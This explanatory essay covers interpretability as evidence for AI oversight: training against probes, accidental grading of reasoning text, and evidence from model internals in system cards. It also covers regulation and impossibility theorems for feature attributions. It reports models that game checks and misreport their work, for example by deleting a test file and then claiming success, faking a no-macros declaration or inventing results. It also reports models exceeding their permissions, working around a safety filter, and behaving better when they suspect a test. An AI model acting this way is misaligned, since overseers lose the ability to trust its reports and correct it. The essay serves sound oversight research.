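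Gemma averaged 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it does not seem to have raised its score by making fewer claims. During training, Prasad and colleagues applied the reward probes to a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text, so the trained model could not raise its score by changing its own internals. It could still have learned to write text that produced misleading activity in the frozen copy. The researchers conclude that correcting errors was easier to learn than evading the probes, but accept that this might change with more training. Gemini supplied the probes' labels and judged the final results, so text that Gemini wrongly judged to be accurate could have been counted as an improvement. The team checked samples by hand to guard against this.

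The flagging probes were not part of the reward, so they are a more independent check. On the trained model, 85% of their flags were correct, but they caught only 56% of the false statements.

### What a clean reading is worth afterwards

Suppose a developer builds 1,000 models, 100 of which have a serious fault. A probe flags 80 of the faulty models and none of the others. If the developer discards those 80, the other 920 pass, and 20 of them (2.2%) are faulty.

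Now suppose the developer keeps the 80 models and trains them until the probe finds nothing. This repairs 60 of them, while the other 20 keep the fault in a form the probe misses. Training has removed most of the faults, but all 1,000 models now pass, so a pass no longer distinguishes a sound model from a faulty one. Of the 1,000, 40 (4%) are faulty. An overseer who doesn't know about the training would still put the risk that a passing model is faulty at 2.2%.

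The developer may reasonably prefer the second approach, which produces more working models. But overseers then need a check that the developer did not use in training, and they need to know which checks the developer left out.

### Whether to reserve some signals for oversight

For this reason, some safety researchers call the use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique". One of them warns in *goodfire and training on interpretability* that training pressure on any such technique eventually degrades it. A developer that has trained away bad behaviour can still look for signs of it in the model's reasoning text. If the developer has trained on that text too, it can look at the model's internals. If it then trains on the internals and the warning signs disappear, it may have no other way to check whether the bad behaviour remains.

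*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputes this. It argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that nobody has established that internal measures are worse than the others. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing someone is watching. The essay also questions how much useful monitoring there is to protect, because its author doesn't yet trust any lie detector for language models.

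Goodfire argues that developers should avoid working against what training teaches the model. In the postcode example, the probe works against training because the model loses accuracy when it stops using postcodes. If some other fact about applicants predicted repayment equally well, even a leaky probe could lead the model to use that fact instead. The Google DeepMind essay similarly suggests that internal signals will work best where a model could fit its training data in either a good way or a bad way. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) also tentatively favours more training on imperfect measures, but acknowledges that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

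People disagree about whether probes would still work on a model trained against one. The essay predicts that after training against a fixed probe, researchers could probably fit a new one that works. It considers retraining the probe throughout more dangerous, because the model's internals might become hard to probe at all. Commenters on the essay worry that using a probe's score as a reward could damage other probes too. But one commenter notes that developers have long used reward models, which are much like probes on a model's last layer, with no obvious harm to interpretability so far.

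The essay makes a good case for researching these methods, but a weaker one for using them in models that overseers must judge. A developer could first train models with planted faults against one signal, then count how many of the faults are still caught by the checks it kept out of training. Without such a test, an overseer has little reason to assume that a second probe for the same concept is unaffected by the training. One commenter fears that companies will instead use any profitable method until someone proves it harmful.

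### What developers disclosed in 2026

Leading developers say they keep at least some signals out of training, but have not always managed it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, states that the company does not train against reasoning text or monitors of internal activity, with two exceptions. The company had filtered some training examples using earlier models' reasoning, and a technical error had given the programs that calculate rewards access to reasoning text in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the practice attempts from which a model learns by reward. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

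Anthropic also says it tries to keep its audits and monitors useful as evidence by not training on them. When one reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simpler test for it and develop a fix against that test, using training data from a third source. This is sensible, but Anthropic acknowledges that the findings still influence training indirectly. For example, after early users inside the company saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this, without copying the situations in which it had happened.

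The estimates of the reasoning leak later changed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes an August report in which Anthropic put the share of training episodes with leaked reasoning at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The 5.1% may not measure the same thing as April's 8%. Anthropic admitted that it had more than once found further leaks after believing it had removed nearly all of them. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic also thinks the leak made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, though it sees no sign that the reasoning became less faithful.

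The safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) that such errors could make a developer's safety assessments untrustworthy. It adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reasoning text, so the errors only slightly weakened the report's argument.

OpenAI made a similar disclosure in May. Its policy is not to grade reasoning text during reinforcement learning, but *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated search found that the company had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in monitors' ability to use the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

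Redwood Research examined that evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) and mostly agreed with OpenAI. But Redwood noted that OpenAI's general monitorability score could stay constant even if a model stopped mentioning something rare and important, such as a harmful goal. It put the chance of this at roughly 3%. It also found that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting, and an overseer may have to read it with that suspicion.

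An examiner could partly check the developer's word. Redwood suggests taking random training episodes, changing only the reasoning text and checking whether the reward changes. If it does, the reasoning affects the reward. The test would not detect indirect influence, such as training on transcripts from an older model whose reasoning the developer had graded.

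## Evidence from model internals in frontier developers' safety reports

Outside examiners can test whether a model's reasoning text affects its reward only if the developer gives them access to its training system. Most outsiders lack this access and learn about the most capable models mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, devotes about thirty pages to the model's internal activity. It presents the output of research tools as evidence to readers who cannot run those tools.

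Nearly half of those pages deal with a weakness in the card's other tests, which is that a model that recognises a test might behave well during it and worse afterwards. Anyone reading the transcript can take this into account if the model writes "this looks like a test", but if it writes nothing of the kind, the only trace of that recognition may be in its internal activity.

### How Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness

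Anthropic runs automated audits in which another AI model invents a situation, plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. In one audit, Mythos Preview was the assistant for a fictional credit union. A customer asked to add a beneficiary to some accounts, said power of attorney wouldn't be an issue, and asked what would happen after their death. The model inferred that the customer might be suicidal and gently mentioned a crisis line. Nothing it wrote suggested that it doubted the customer was real.

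The activation verbalizer gave a different result. Anthropic trained this language model, made from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, to describe in words the internal activity at one position in a text. Anthropic applied it just before each reply, where the model being studied often stores information about what it will write next. In the credit union conversation, the verbalizer described an AI safety test and an assistant being graded against a rubric. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can make up details, but considers its output solid evidence when the same concept keeps appearing, especially at several positions.

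The probe is simpler. Anthropic built it like a persona vector, by taking the model's average activity on prompts that describe a situation as a test and subtracting its average activity on matching prompts that don't. The reading is high when new activity resembles the activity on prompts that mention a test.

Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features mostly to search through transcripts from training. It listed worrying concepts, including deception and awareness of evaluation, and found features that matched them. It flagged any transcript in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and dropped those where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. Staff read the worst of the rest. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria,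 which it eventually found.

### What the percentages count

Anthropic removed the audit conversations that openly mentioned testing, then used an AI grader to look for signs that the model was aware of being tested, both in the verbalizer's descriptions and in the model's own words. Of the model's replies in the remaining conversations, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unspoken. For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 sessions in which staff used the model for ordinary coding. The verbalizer's descriptions showed awareness in seven of about 2,700 replies, or roughly 0.3%, and the model never mentioned it.

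The result looks less reassuring when counted by conversation or by investigation. At least one turn showed unspoken awareness in 28.7% of conversations and in most complete investigations, which can contain several conversations, though some of these investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation openly. The figure for conversations is the better starting point for estimating how many test results are in doubt, because a model that recognises a test in one reply may behave differently in all the later ones.

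The low rate in coding sessions shows that the verbalizer doesn't flag test awareness everywhere. But coding sessions are rarely as tense as the audits, which included threats to shut the model down and a customer trying to buy enriched uranium. Anthropic accepts that real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false signs of awareness. The verbalizer flagged awareness in 76 of every 1,000 audit turns. If it would also flag 5% of turns in equally tense real conversations, tension alone could account for about 50 of those 76. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to run the verbalizer on real conversations about crises and crimes.

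The 83.0% is also the share of turns without a *sign* of awareness, and the share without actual awareness may be smaller. The verbalizer read the activity just before each reply, so it could have missed a suspicion that arose during the reply. The card doesn't give the verbalizer's detection rate. The conversations that Anthropic removed could have helped to estimate it, because a good verbalizer should report awareness nearly every time the model is told that it is in a test.

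### When the tools disagree

Anthropic found the probe noisy and only weakly correlated with the judgments based on the verbalizer. It still presents four conversations that both tools flagged, including the one at the credit union, and is more confident in these because the tools agree.

Some agreement would occur by chance. In 1,000 turns, the verbalizer would indicate awareness in about 76, and 50 would be in the top 5% of probe readings. Even if the two results were unrelated, about four turns would be in both groups. Four matching examples are therefore weak evidence without the total number of matches.

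The disagreement also doesn't show which tool is wrong, if either is. The probe may respond to explicit statements that something is a test, while the verbalizer may detect vaguer suspicions. An engineer can read the transcripts that either tool flags, so the disagreement matters little for debugging. But an overseer who wants to know how common test awareness is would get a different estimate from each tool.

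In one coding session, the tools also suggested different motives for the same action. A safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to leave a gap in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote the plan, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two results by proposing that the features indicate that the model is getting around a check, but not that it considers this wrong. That may be correct, but a reader who saw only the features would probably have suspected deceit.

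### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic ran a steering experiment on an earlier version of Mythos Preview to test whether awareness of being tested changes what the model does, which percentages and examples can't establish. The researchers built three vectors from paired prompts that differed in whether an agent recognised a test, whether someone was monitoring its outputs, or whether it behaved differently when observed. They subtracted each vector from the model's activity during audits, about as strongly as they could without producing strange output. As a control, they used vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

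Suppressing the awareness vectors made the model mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

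This is the best evidence in the card because it comes from an intervention with a control. It suggests that ordinary audit scores make the model look somewhat better than it is, but it revealed no dramatic misconduct that awareness of being tested had suppressed. It doesn't show how much of that awareness remained. A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them, and its behaviour under steering would then also look better than its behaviour outside tests.

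The vectors may also represent more than awareness, and subtracting the idea that someone is watching could make a model less careful in general. Another experiment in the card shows that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. The model lacked the credentials for a task and searched a running program's memory for them. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped the search because the model recognised the danger and refused. Weakening the same feature also stopped it, because the model no longer considered searching the memory and used ordinary methods.

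### Two cases of cheating

Anthropic also describes two training episodes in which the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader but the model's text did not. In one, the model had instructions not to use macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and added a variable declaring that it had not. The verbalizer described this variable as a trick to mislead whatever was checking the work.

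In the other episode, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so the model deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions included worry about a penalty for deleting tests, and they referred to the grader at about 10% of positions in the transcript.

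Anthropic found related autoencoder features, including one for self-aware rule-breaking, but none for awareness of a grader. It trusts the verbalizer here because the descriptions mentioned the grader so often, and it suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but then the missing feature could not count against the hypothesis. The repeated descriptions aren't independent evidence, since they come from one tool applied to one conversation. The instructions also stated that most of the model's reward depended on the failing tests, so the descriptions could have been elaborations of that sentence.

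Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader caused the behaviour in either episode. It could have removed the sentence about rewards to see whether the descriptions changed, or suppressed the relevant activity to see whether the model still deleted the file.

An engineer can fix the problem without knowing why the model deleted a test. She can see the deletion in the transcript and change the task so that deleting a test earns nothing. An overseer has more need to know the reason, because a model that cheats out of confusion about its instructions calls for different safeguards from one that cheats while thinking about how to get past a grader.

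### What the evidence could support

Many of these findings are good enough to direct further investigation. For example, unspoken awareness was especially common in scenarios that involved shutdown or gave the model a lot of autonomy, so the auditors know which scenarios to make more realistic. If the verbalizer was wrong about those scenarios, the auditors will only have wasted some work.

Justifying the model's release requires the stronger claim that it would behave acceptably even when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic's risk assessment, published alongside the card, supports this claim mainly with monitored use of the model by Anthropic's own staff. Because this use is real, the model can't be behaving well merely because it has recognised a test. But staff rarely put the model in extreme or hostile situations, so for those Anthropic depends on the audits and the steering experiment.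 Evidence from the model's internals therefore matters most in these situations, where Anthropic has the least other evidence. Yet Anthropic admits that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real.

Anthropic has tested its audits on deliberately misaligned models in four exercises. The audits caught the misaligned models in the first three but missed the one in the most recent. That model introduced bugs into code, but only after it had used the same memory file over several sessions. The audit never tested it under those conditions, though Anthropic's routine monitoring caught the behaviour. A similar exercise could test the steering method, using models trained to misbehave only when they see no sign of a test. If steering exposed nearly all of them, and Anthropic then repeated the experiment on the version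 it planned to release, finding no misbehaviour would be much stronger evidence than it is now.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, mostly because the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, so the findings in the April card never had to support a general release.

### Later cards and another developer

Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, went on general release in September. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both puts the evidence from internals in a section on how reliable the other alignment tests are. That placement makes sense because a sign of unspoken awareness is mainly a reason to doubt a good test result.

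This time, an investigator based on Claude read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder, which also turns internal activity into words, and looked for places where the activity differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Anthropic lists ten patterns, such as leaving out a caveat that the model's activity marked as important, or acting as if the user had approved something they had not. It concludes that none indicates a significant misalignment concern.

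The card gives no rates for these patterns. Rates would have been hard to interpret, because monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning and all the internal activity came from an early version of the model. In one of the two detailed examples, the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no means of running code. A reader can tell from the transcript alone that the statement was false. The autoencoder's output also indicates that the model's activity represented the result as invented, which would make the statement closer to a lie than a mistake.

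The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that awareness of evaluation might be more common than the company believed. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, does include rates of this awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a second model scores it from 1 to 10 for awareness that shapes a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

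| Card | What Anthropic examined | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview | Turns in audits, compared with coding sessions | Awareness in 7.6% of turns |
| September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Transcripts already flagged as concerning | Ten patterns, no rates |
| November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Whole audit transcripts | 43% scored 6 or higher |

The 7.6% and 43% figures, recorded seven months apart, are not directly comparable. A transcript has more chances to show awareness than a single turn does, but a score of 6 also requires that the awareness be linked to something the model did, which the April figure did not require. The comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 is sounder because Anthropic scored both in the same way.

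cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Taken literally, a score of 6 means that the model chose differently because it suspected a test. But the scorer reaches this conclusion by reading descriptions of the model's activity, and only an intervention could show what the model would otherwise have done.

According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor that reasoning. That decision may be reasonable, but monitoring is one of the ways to find out whether a model is aligned, so OpenAI was relying more on alignment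 just as alignment became harder to check.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can examine a card's definitions and arithmetic, compare it with earlier cards, and test the released model's behaviour. They cannot run the verbalizer on Mythos Preview's activity, see which transcripts Anthropic left out, or repeat an experiment on an early version that no one outside the company can use.

Behavioural tests can still reveal a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside researcher gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts it to cheat, and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment needed no access to internals, and it measured the direction and size of an effect, as cheema had wanted.

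The work, which peralice calls very tentative, covers one task, picked because a similar change had been the most revealing in earlier tests. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from suspecting it unprompted. If the effects were the same, an audit that the model recognised would find only about a fifth of the cheating that occurs when the model suspects nothing.

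Even ordinary test scores can be impossible for outsiders to confirm. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre for AI safety, compared Anthropic's June card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on internal software, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. If outsiders can't repeat a benchmark, which needs only the model's answers, they are much less likely to be able to confirm a reading of the model's internals.

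Simula also criticises how the card presents bad news. In tests, the UK's AI safety institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The card reports this result under a reassuring headline. The reviewers found similar problems at other developers, and judged Anthropic more open than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into training data. Careful reading like theirs can expose misleading emphasis only in results that the developer has published.

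### The case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR argues that checking developers' claims is premature, because their claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. She wants developers and independent investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgment.

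Publication would let competitors copy safety methods that work, which they struggle to do from today's system cards. It would also let scientists with no financial interest in faster development help set standards. And it would help people judge the evaluators, since a company can more easily hire a friendly evaluator when the public sees only a verdict.

The April card illustrates her point. A claim that awareness of testing poses a low risk to Anthropic's conclusions is hard to dispute. If Anthropic published the verbalizer's descriptions for a random sample of turns, other researchers could judge for themselves which turns showed awareness, and might reclassify many of the 9.4% that Anthropic called ambiguous. Counting all of those as aware would raise the share judged aware from 7.6% to 17.0%.

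Cotra accepts that full transparency is unrealistic because evaluators have limited time and must protect companies' intellectual property. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

### What regulators can demand

Governments can obtain evidence that the public cannot. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers choose their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and it gives government bodies a role in verifying that evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, supports this approach because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules and developers have most of the expertise. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

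Verification is the weaker half so far. Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Independent experts may be hard to find. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

The European Union's AI Office has had stronger powers since August 2, 2026. Martino Lena explains that the office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. For example, it could ask Anthropic for the rates missing from the September card or the audit transcripts behind the 43%.

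The Office can't tell from documents alone which results depend on a judgment call. In practice, developers show compliance through a voluntary code that lets them define what is relevant. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted every refusal as a success when measuring GPT-6 Astra's dangerous abilities, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but nothing in the card marks it as a judgment call. She proposes that the Office publish a list of the points where developers must make such decisions and require them to explain each decision. For evidence from model internals, the list might include where in a text to read the model's activity, how to handle ambiguous cases, and which version of the model to study.

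### Why developers hold back

Anthropic says it redacted some passages of its April risk assessment because they would make misuse of the model more likely, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Technical staff can read the full text, and Anthropic promised to give some outside reviewers access and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Publishing audit scenarios could also put them in the training data of later models and make those tests easier to recognise, though Anthropic does not give this reason for redaction in the assessment.

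These are good reasons to withhold some transcripts and the details of how to build the tools. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a detection rate, the number of transcripts examined, or the overlap between two methods, which would help a competitor very little. And the developer itself decides whether the public benefit justifies disclosure, at least until the outside reviewers comment.

Confidential access could let overseers see most of what a developer can't publish, but it has often depended on the developer's goodwill. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Such evaluators could draw their own random sample of transcripts, run the verbalizer on them and repeat the steering experiment on the model version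 the company intends to release.

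## Whether one method can serve every purpose

An outside evaluator working inside an AI company could use the same tools as its engineers. That would solve the problem of access, but a tool that works for debugging might still produce the wrong kind of explanation for regulators and affected people. For feature attributions, researchers have proved that better software cannot remove all of this difficulty.

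### Useful advice and consistent advice

A refused applicant wants an explanation that points to a change that would get her accepted. An auditor may want similar applicants to get similar explanations, because very different advice to two nearly identical people looks arbitrary. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no attribution method can always meet both demands.

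One of the three had struggled to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card, so their running example is a program that accepts a photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus that of the person, scaled so that the program accepts a photo if $x \geq 1$ or $x \leq -1$. Suppose applicants can change $x$ by at most 1. The attribution $\varphi(x)$ is then a single number, negative if the applicant should darken the background and positive if she should lighten it.

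A photo at −0.1 is 0.9 away from −1 but 1.1 away from 1, so its attribution has to be negative. By the same reasoning, the attribution has to be negative for every rejected photo below zero and positive for every one above it. If the attribution varies continuously with the photo, it must pass through zero somewhere, which can only happen at $x=0$. But someone with a photo at 0 could succeed by moving it in either direction, and an attribution of zero gives her no direction to move in.

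The general theorem allows any number of features. An attribution provides recourse if, whenever the applicant can reach some input $y$ that would satisfy her, $\varphi(x)=\alpha(y-x)$ for one such $y$ and some $\alpha>0$. Any useful direction will do, and the size of the numbers doesn't matter. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Whether she is satisfied depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
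- For some pair of outputs, moving from the first to the second would satisfy her, but staying at the first would not.
- Her permitted changes include moves along a line longer than the distance she can cover.

Then, for some continuous model, no attribution both provides recourse everywhere and varies continuously. The proof uses a model like the photo checker, with one output in the middle of the line and a better one towards both ends, and repeats the argument above.

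A method may fail on very few inputs. If the model's score is $x^2-1$, the attribution method SmoothGrad gives $2x$, which points the right way for every rejected photo except one at exactly 0. But attributions near zero are easily lost in rounding, and Fokkema and colleagues found a rejected photo for which every method they tried was useless. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value, but lightening the whole picture evenly doesn't improve the contrast.

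The conflict also disappears under some conditions. If applicants could change $x$ by only 0.9, nobody between −0.1 and 0.1 could succeed, so the attribution could pass through zero there without applicants losing useful information. Another condition is that the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Linear models are the simplest example. Each refused person then has a single nearest accepted input, and an attribution that points there satisfies both demands.

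When the two demands conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would keep the useful advice and let it change abruptly. They also suggest listing every direction that works. If applicants could change $x$ by 1.5, the list would go from "darken" to "darken or lighten" to "lighten" as $x$ rose, and an auditor could hardly call that arbitrary. The theorem therefore rules out serving both readers with a single direction, but a longer explanation might serve both.

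### The same attribution for opposite models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more damaging result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, about attributions that are both complete and linear. Attributions are complete in the arithmetical sense if they sum to the difference between the model's output and its output for the reference. They are linear if, when a model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its effect would get alone. Shapley values have both properties.

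Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 dollars, the reference applicant earns 80,000, and income is the only feature. Here are the approval scores from two invented models:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 50,000 (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 80,000 (the reference) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Because each model has only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 for both. A pay rise to 60,000 would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, but she can't tell from the attribution which model applies to her.

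The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the reference data include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the possible models include ones that behave in either of two ways inside it and continue in straight-line pieces outside. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Now take any rule that reads only the attribution and decides whether the model's score rises or falls with income near the applicant. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity its worst-case chance of being right about a falling one. Then

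$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves this, with one half for each.

The proof works because a model's behaviour far from the applicant affects the attribution but not the model's behaviour near her. Adjusting the distant behaviour can give any attribution to a model with any local behaviour, so some rising model and some falling model share an attribution. Suppose a rule answers "falling" with probability $h$ given that attribution. It is then correct for the falling model with probability $h$ and for the rising model with probability $1-h$, and these add up to 1. Linearity extends the argument to several features, because when a model uses only one of them, that feature gets the whole attribution.

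This is a worst case over all models in the class, and attributions might work better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether attributions revealed which way to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour on inputs close to the applicant's did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

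Engineers ask the second of those questions when they suspect a shortcut, so the theorem is as much a problem for debugging as for justification. But engineers can work around it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which an applicant who has only a letter can't do. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, any large effect must extend over a range of inputs, and random trials will eventually land in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of models whose output moves by more than 1% when the features change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

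Neither theorem rules out a shared method that runs the model instead of summarising it. Attributions remain accurate for linear models, and gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in each feature, remain accurate for sufficiently small changes. Shapley values still correctly divide the difference between the model's output and the reference output among the features.

### Replies since 2025

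Later work has mostly extended these results. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what someone learns about a model from an explanation of one decision. They start with every model that would give the applicant her score, then keep those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the first, meaning its models are less able to fit random data. By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Counterfactuals become informative once the reader knows a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

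Günther and colleagues conclude that developers should publish such limits alongside their explanations, or show that an explanation also holds for similar applicants. This is good advice for anyone writing to a regulator, provided the regulator can verify the limit. But they go too far when they call current explanations meaningless without such limits. An applicant who learns that another 5,000 dollars of income would have got her the loan has learned what she needed to know, even if she learns nothing else about the model.

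*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to its attributions, but they could still give wrong answers to questions about local behaviour.

A newer theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), shows that when two features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, with no ties. For example, two equally good models, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can rank income and the ratio of debt to income in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must then change between the models, so it isn't stable, and a complete ranking can't avoid the conflict by calling the features tied. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68%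 of 77 public datasets.

One proposed remedy for unstable feature rankings is to average SHAP values over 25 or more models and report ties where the order is unclear. This suits a scientist, who wants to learn about the world rather than about one model's random start. But a refused applicant's notice has to describe the factors scored by the model used to refuse her, even if a retrained model would have ranked them differently.

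### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining complex models and use readable ones instead. A readable model, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules, needs no separate explanation that could misrepresent it.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested how well explanations of complex models predict the models' outputs on new cases. They turned each explanation into a curve for every feature and added up the curves to make the predictions. Across 13 real datasets, SHAP did best and reproduced about 80% of the variance in the models' outputs, while LIME reproduced 54%. SHAP values add up exactly for each person they explain, so the remaining variance is lost in generalising from those people to others. That loss would matter more to a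 regulator who wants to know how a model treats everyone than to an applicant.

Researchers still disagree about how much accuracy readable models give up. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, set out the simple argument that they must give up some. Readable models $I$ are a subset of all models $M$, so

$$\max_{f\in I}\,\text{performance}(f)\;\le\;\max_{f\in M}\,\text{performance}(f)$$

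But the two sides can be equal, and a developer with limited data may never find the best complex model anyway.

The evidence suggests that how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model depends on the task. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which complex models were more accurate than readable ones, but by a limited margin. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off, but also found that readable models were not inherently more explainable. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), readable models should match the accuracy of complex ones where the relationships in the data are simple or well understood, and match it less closely where the patterns are subtle or the data have very many dimensions. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes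 the trade-off as contentious.

Making a model more readable can also take more computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

A readable model is therefore a sensible default for a lender that scores thirty familiar facts about each applicant, but it is not an option for a chatbot, because nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation or write software.

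Even where a readable model is an option, being able to read it doesn't settle whether a decision was justified. The rule "Refuse anyone from these twelve postcodes" is easy to read, but a lender might have adopted it to keep out Black applicants. Someone who reads the rule learns what the lender has to justify, but not the lender's reasons for it. Readers can also miss visible faults, as some data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues did when they looked at charts of a readable model.

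### Models built around human concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which Orgad and colleagues mention as a way to give experts control, are a compromise. The first stage turns raw data into scores for concepts that people chose, and the second stage makes the decision from those scores alone. Suppose a bank uses such a model on a small company's bank statements and business plan. The first stage scores the company for steady revenue, existing debt and the owner's experience, and the second adds the scores using fixed weights.

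This method comes close to serving everyone. An engineer can correct one concept score and see whether the decision changes, a regulator can read the weights, and the owner can object that her revenue is steady.

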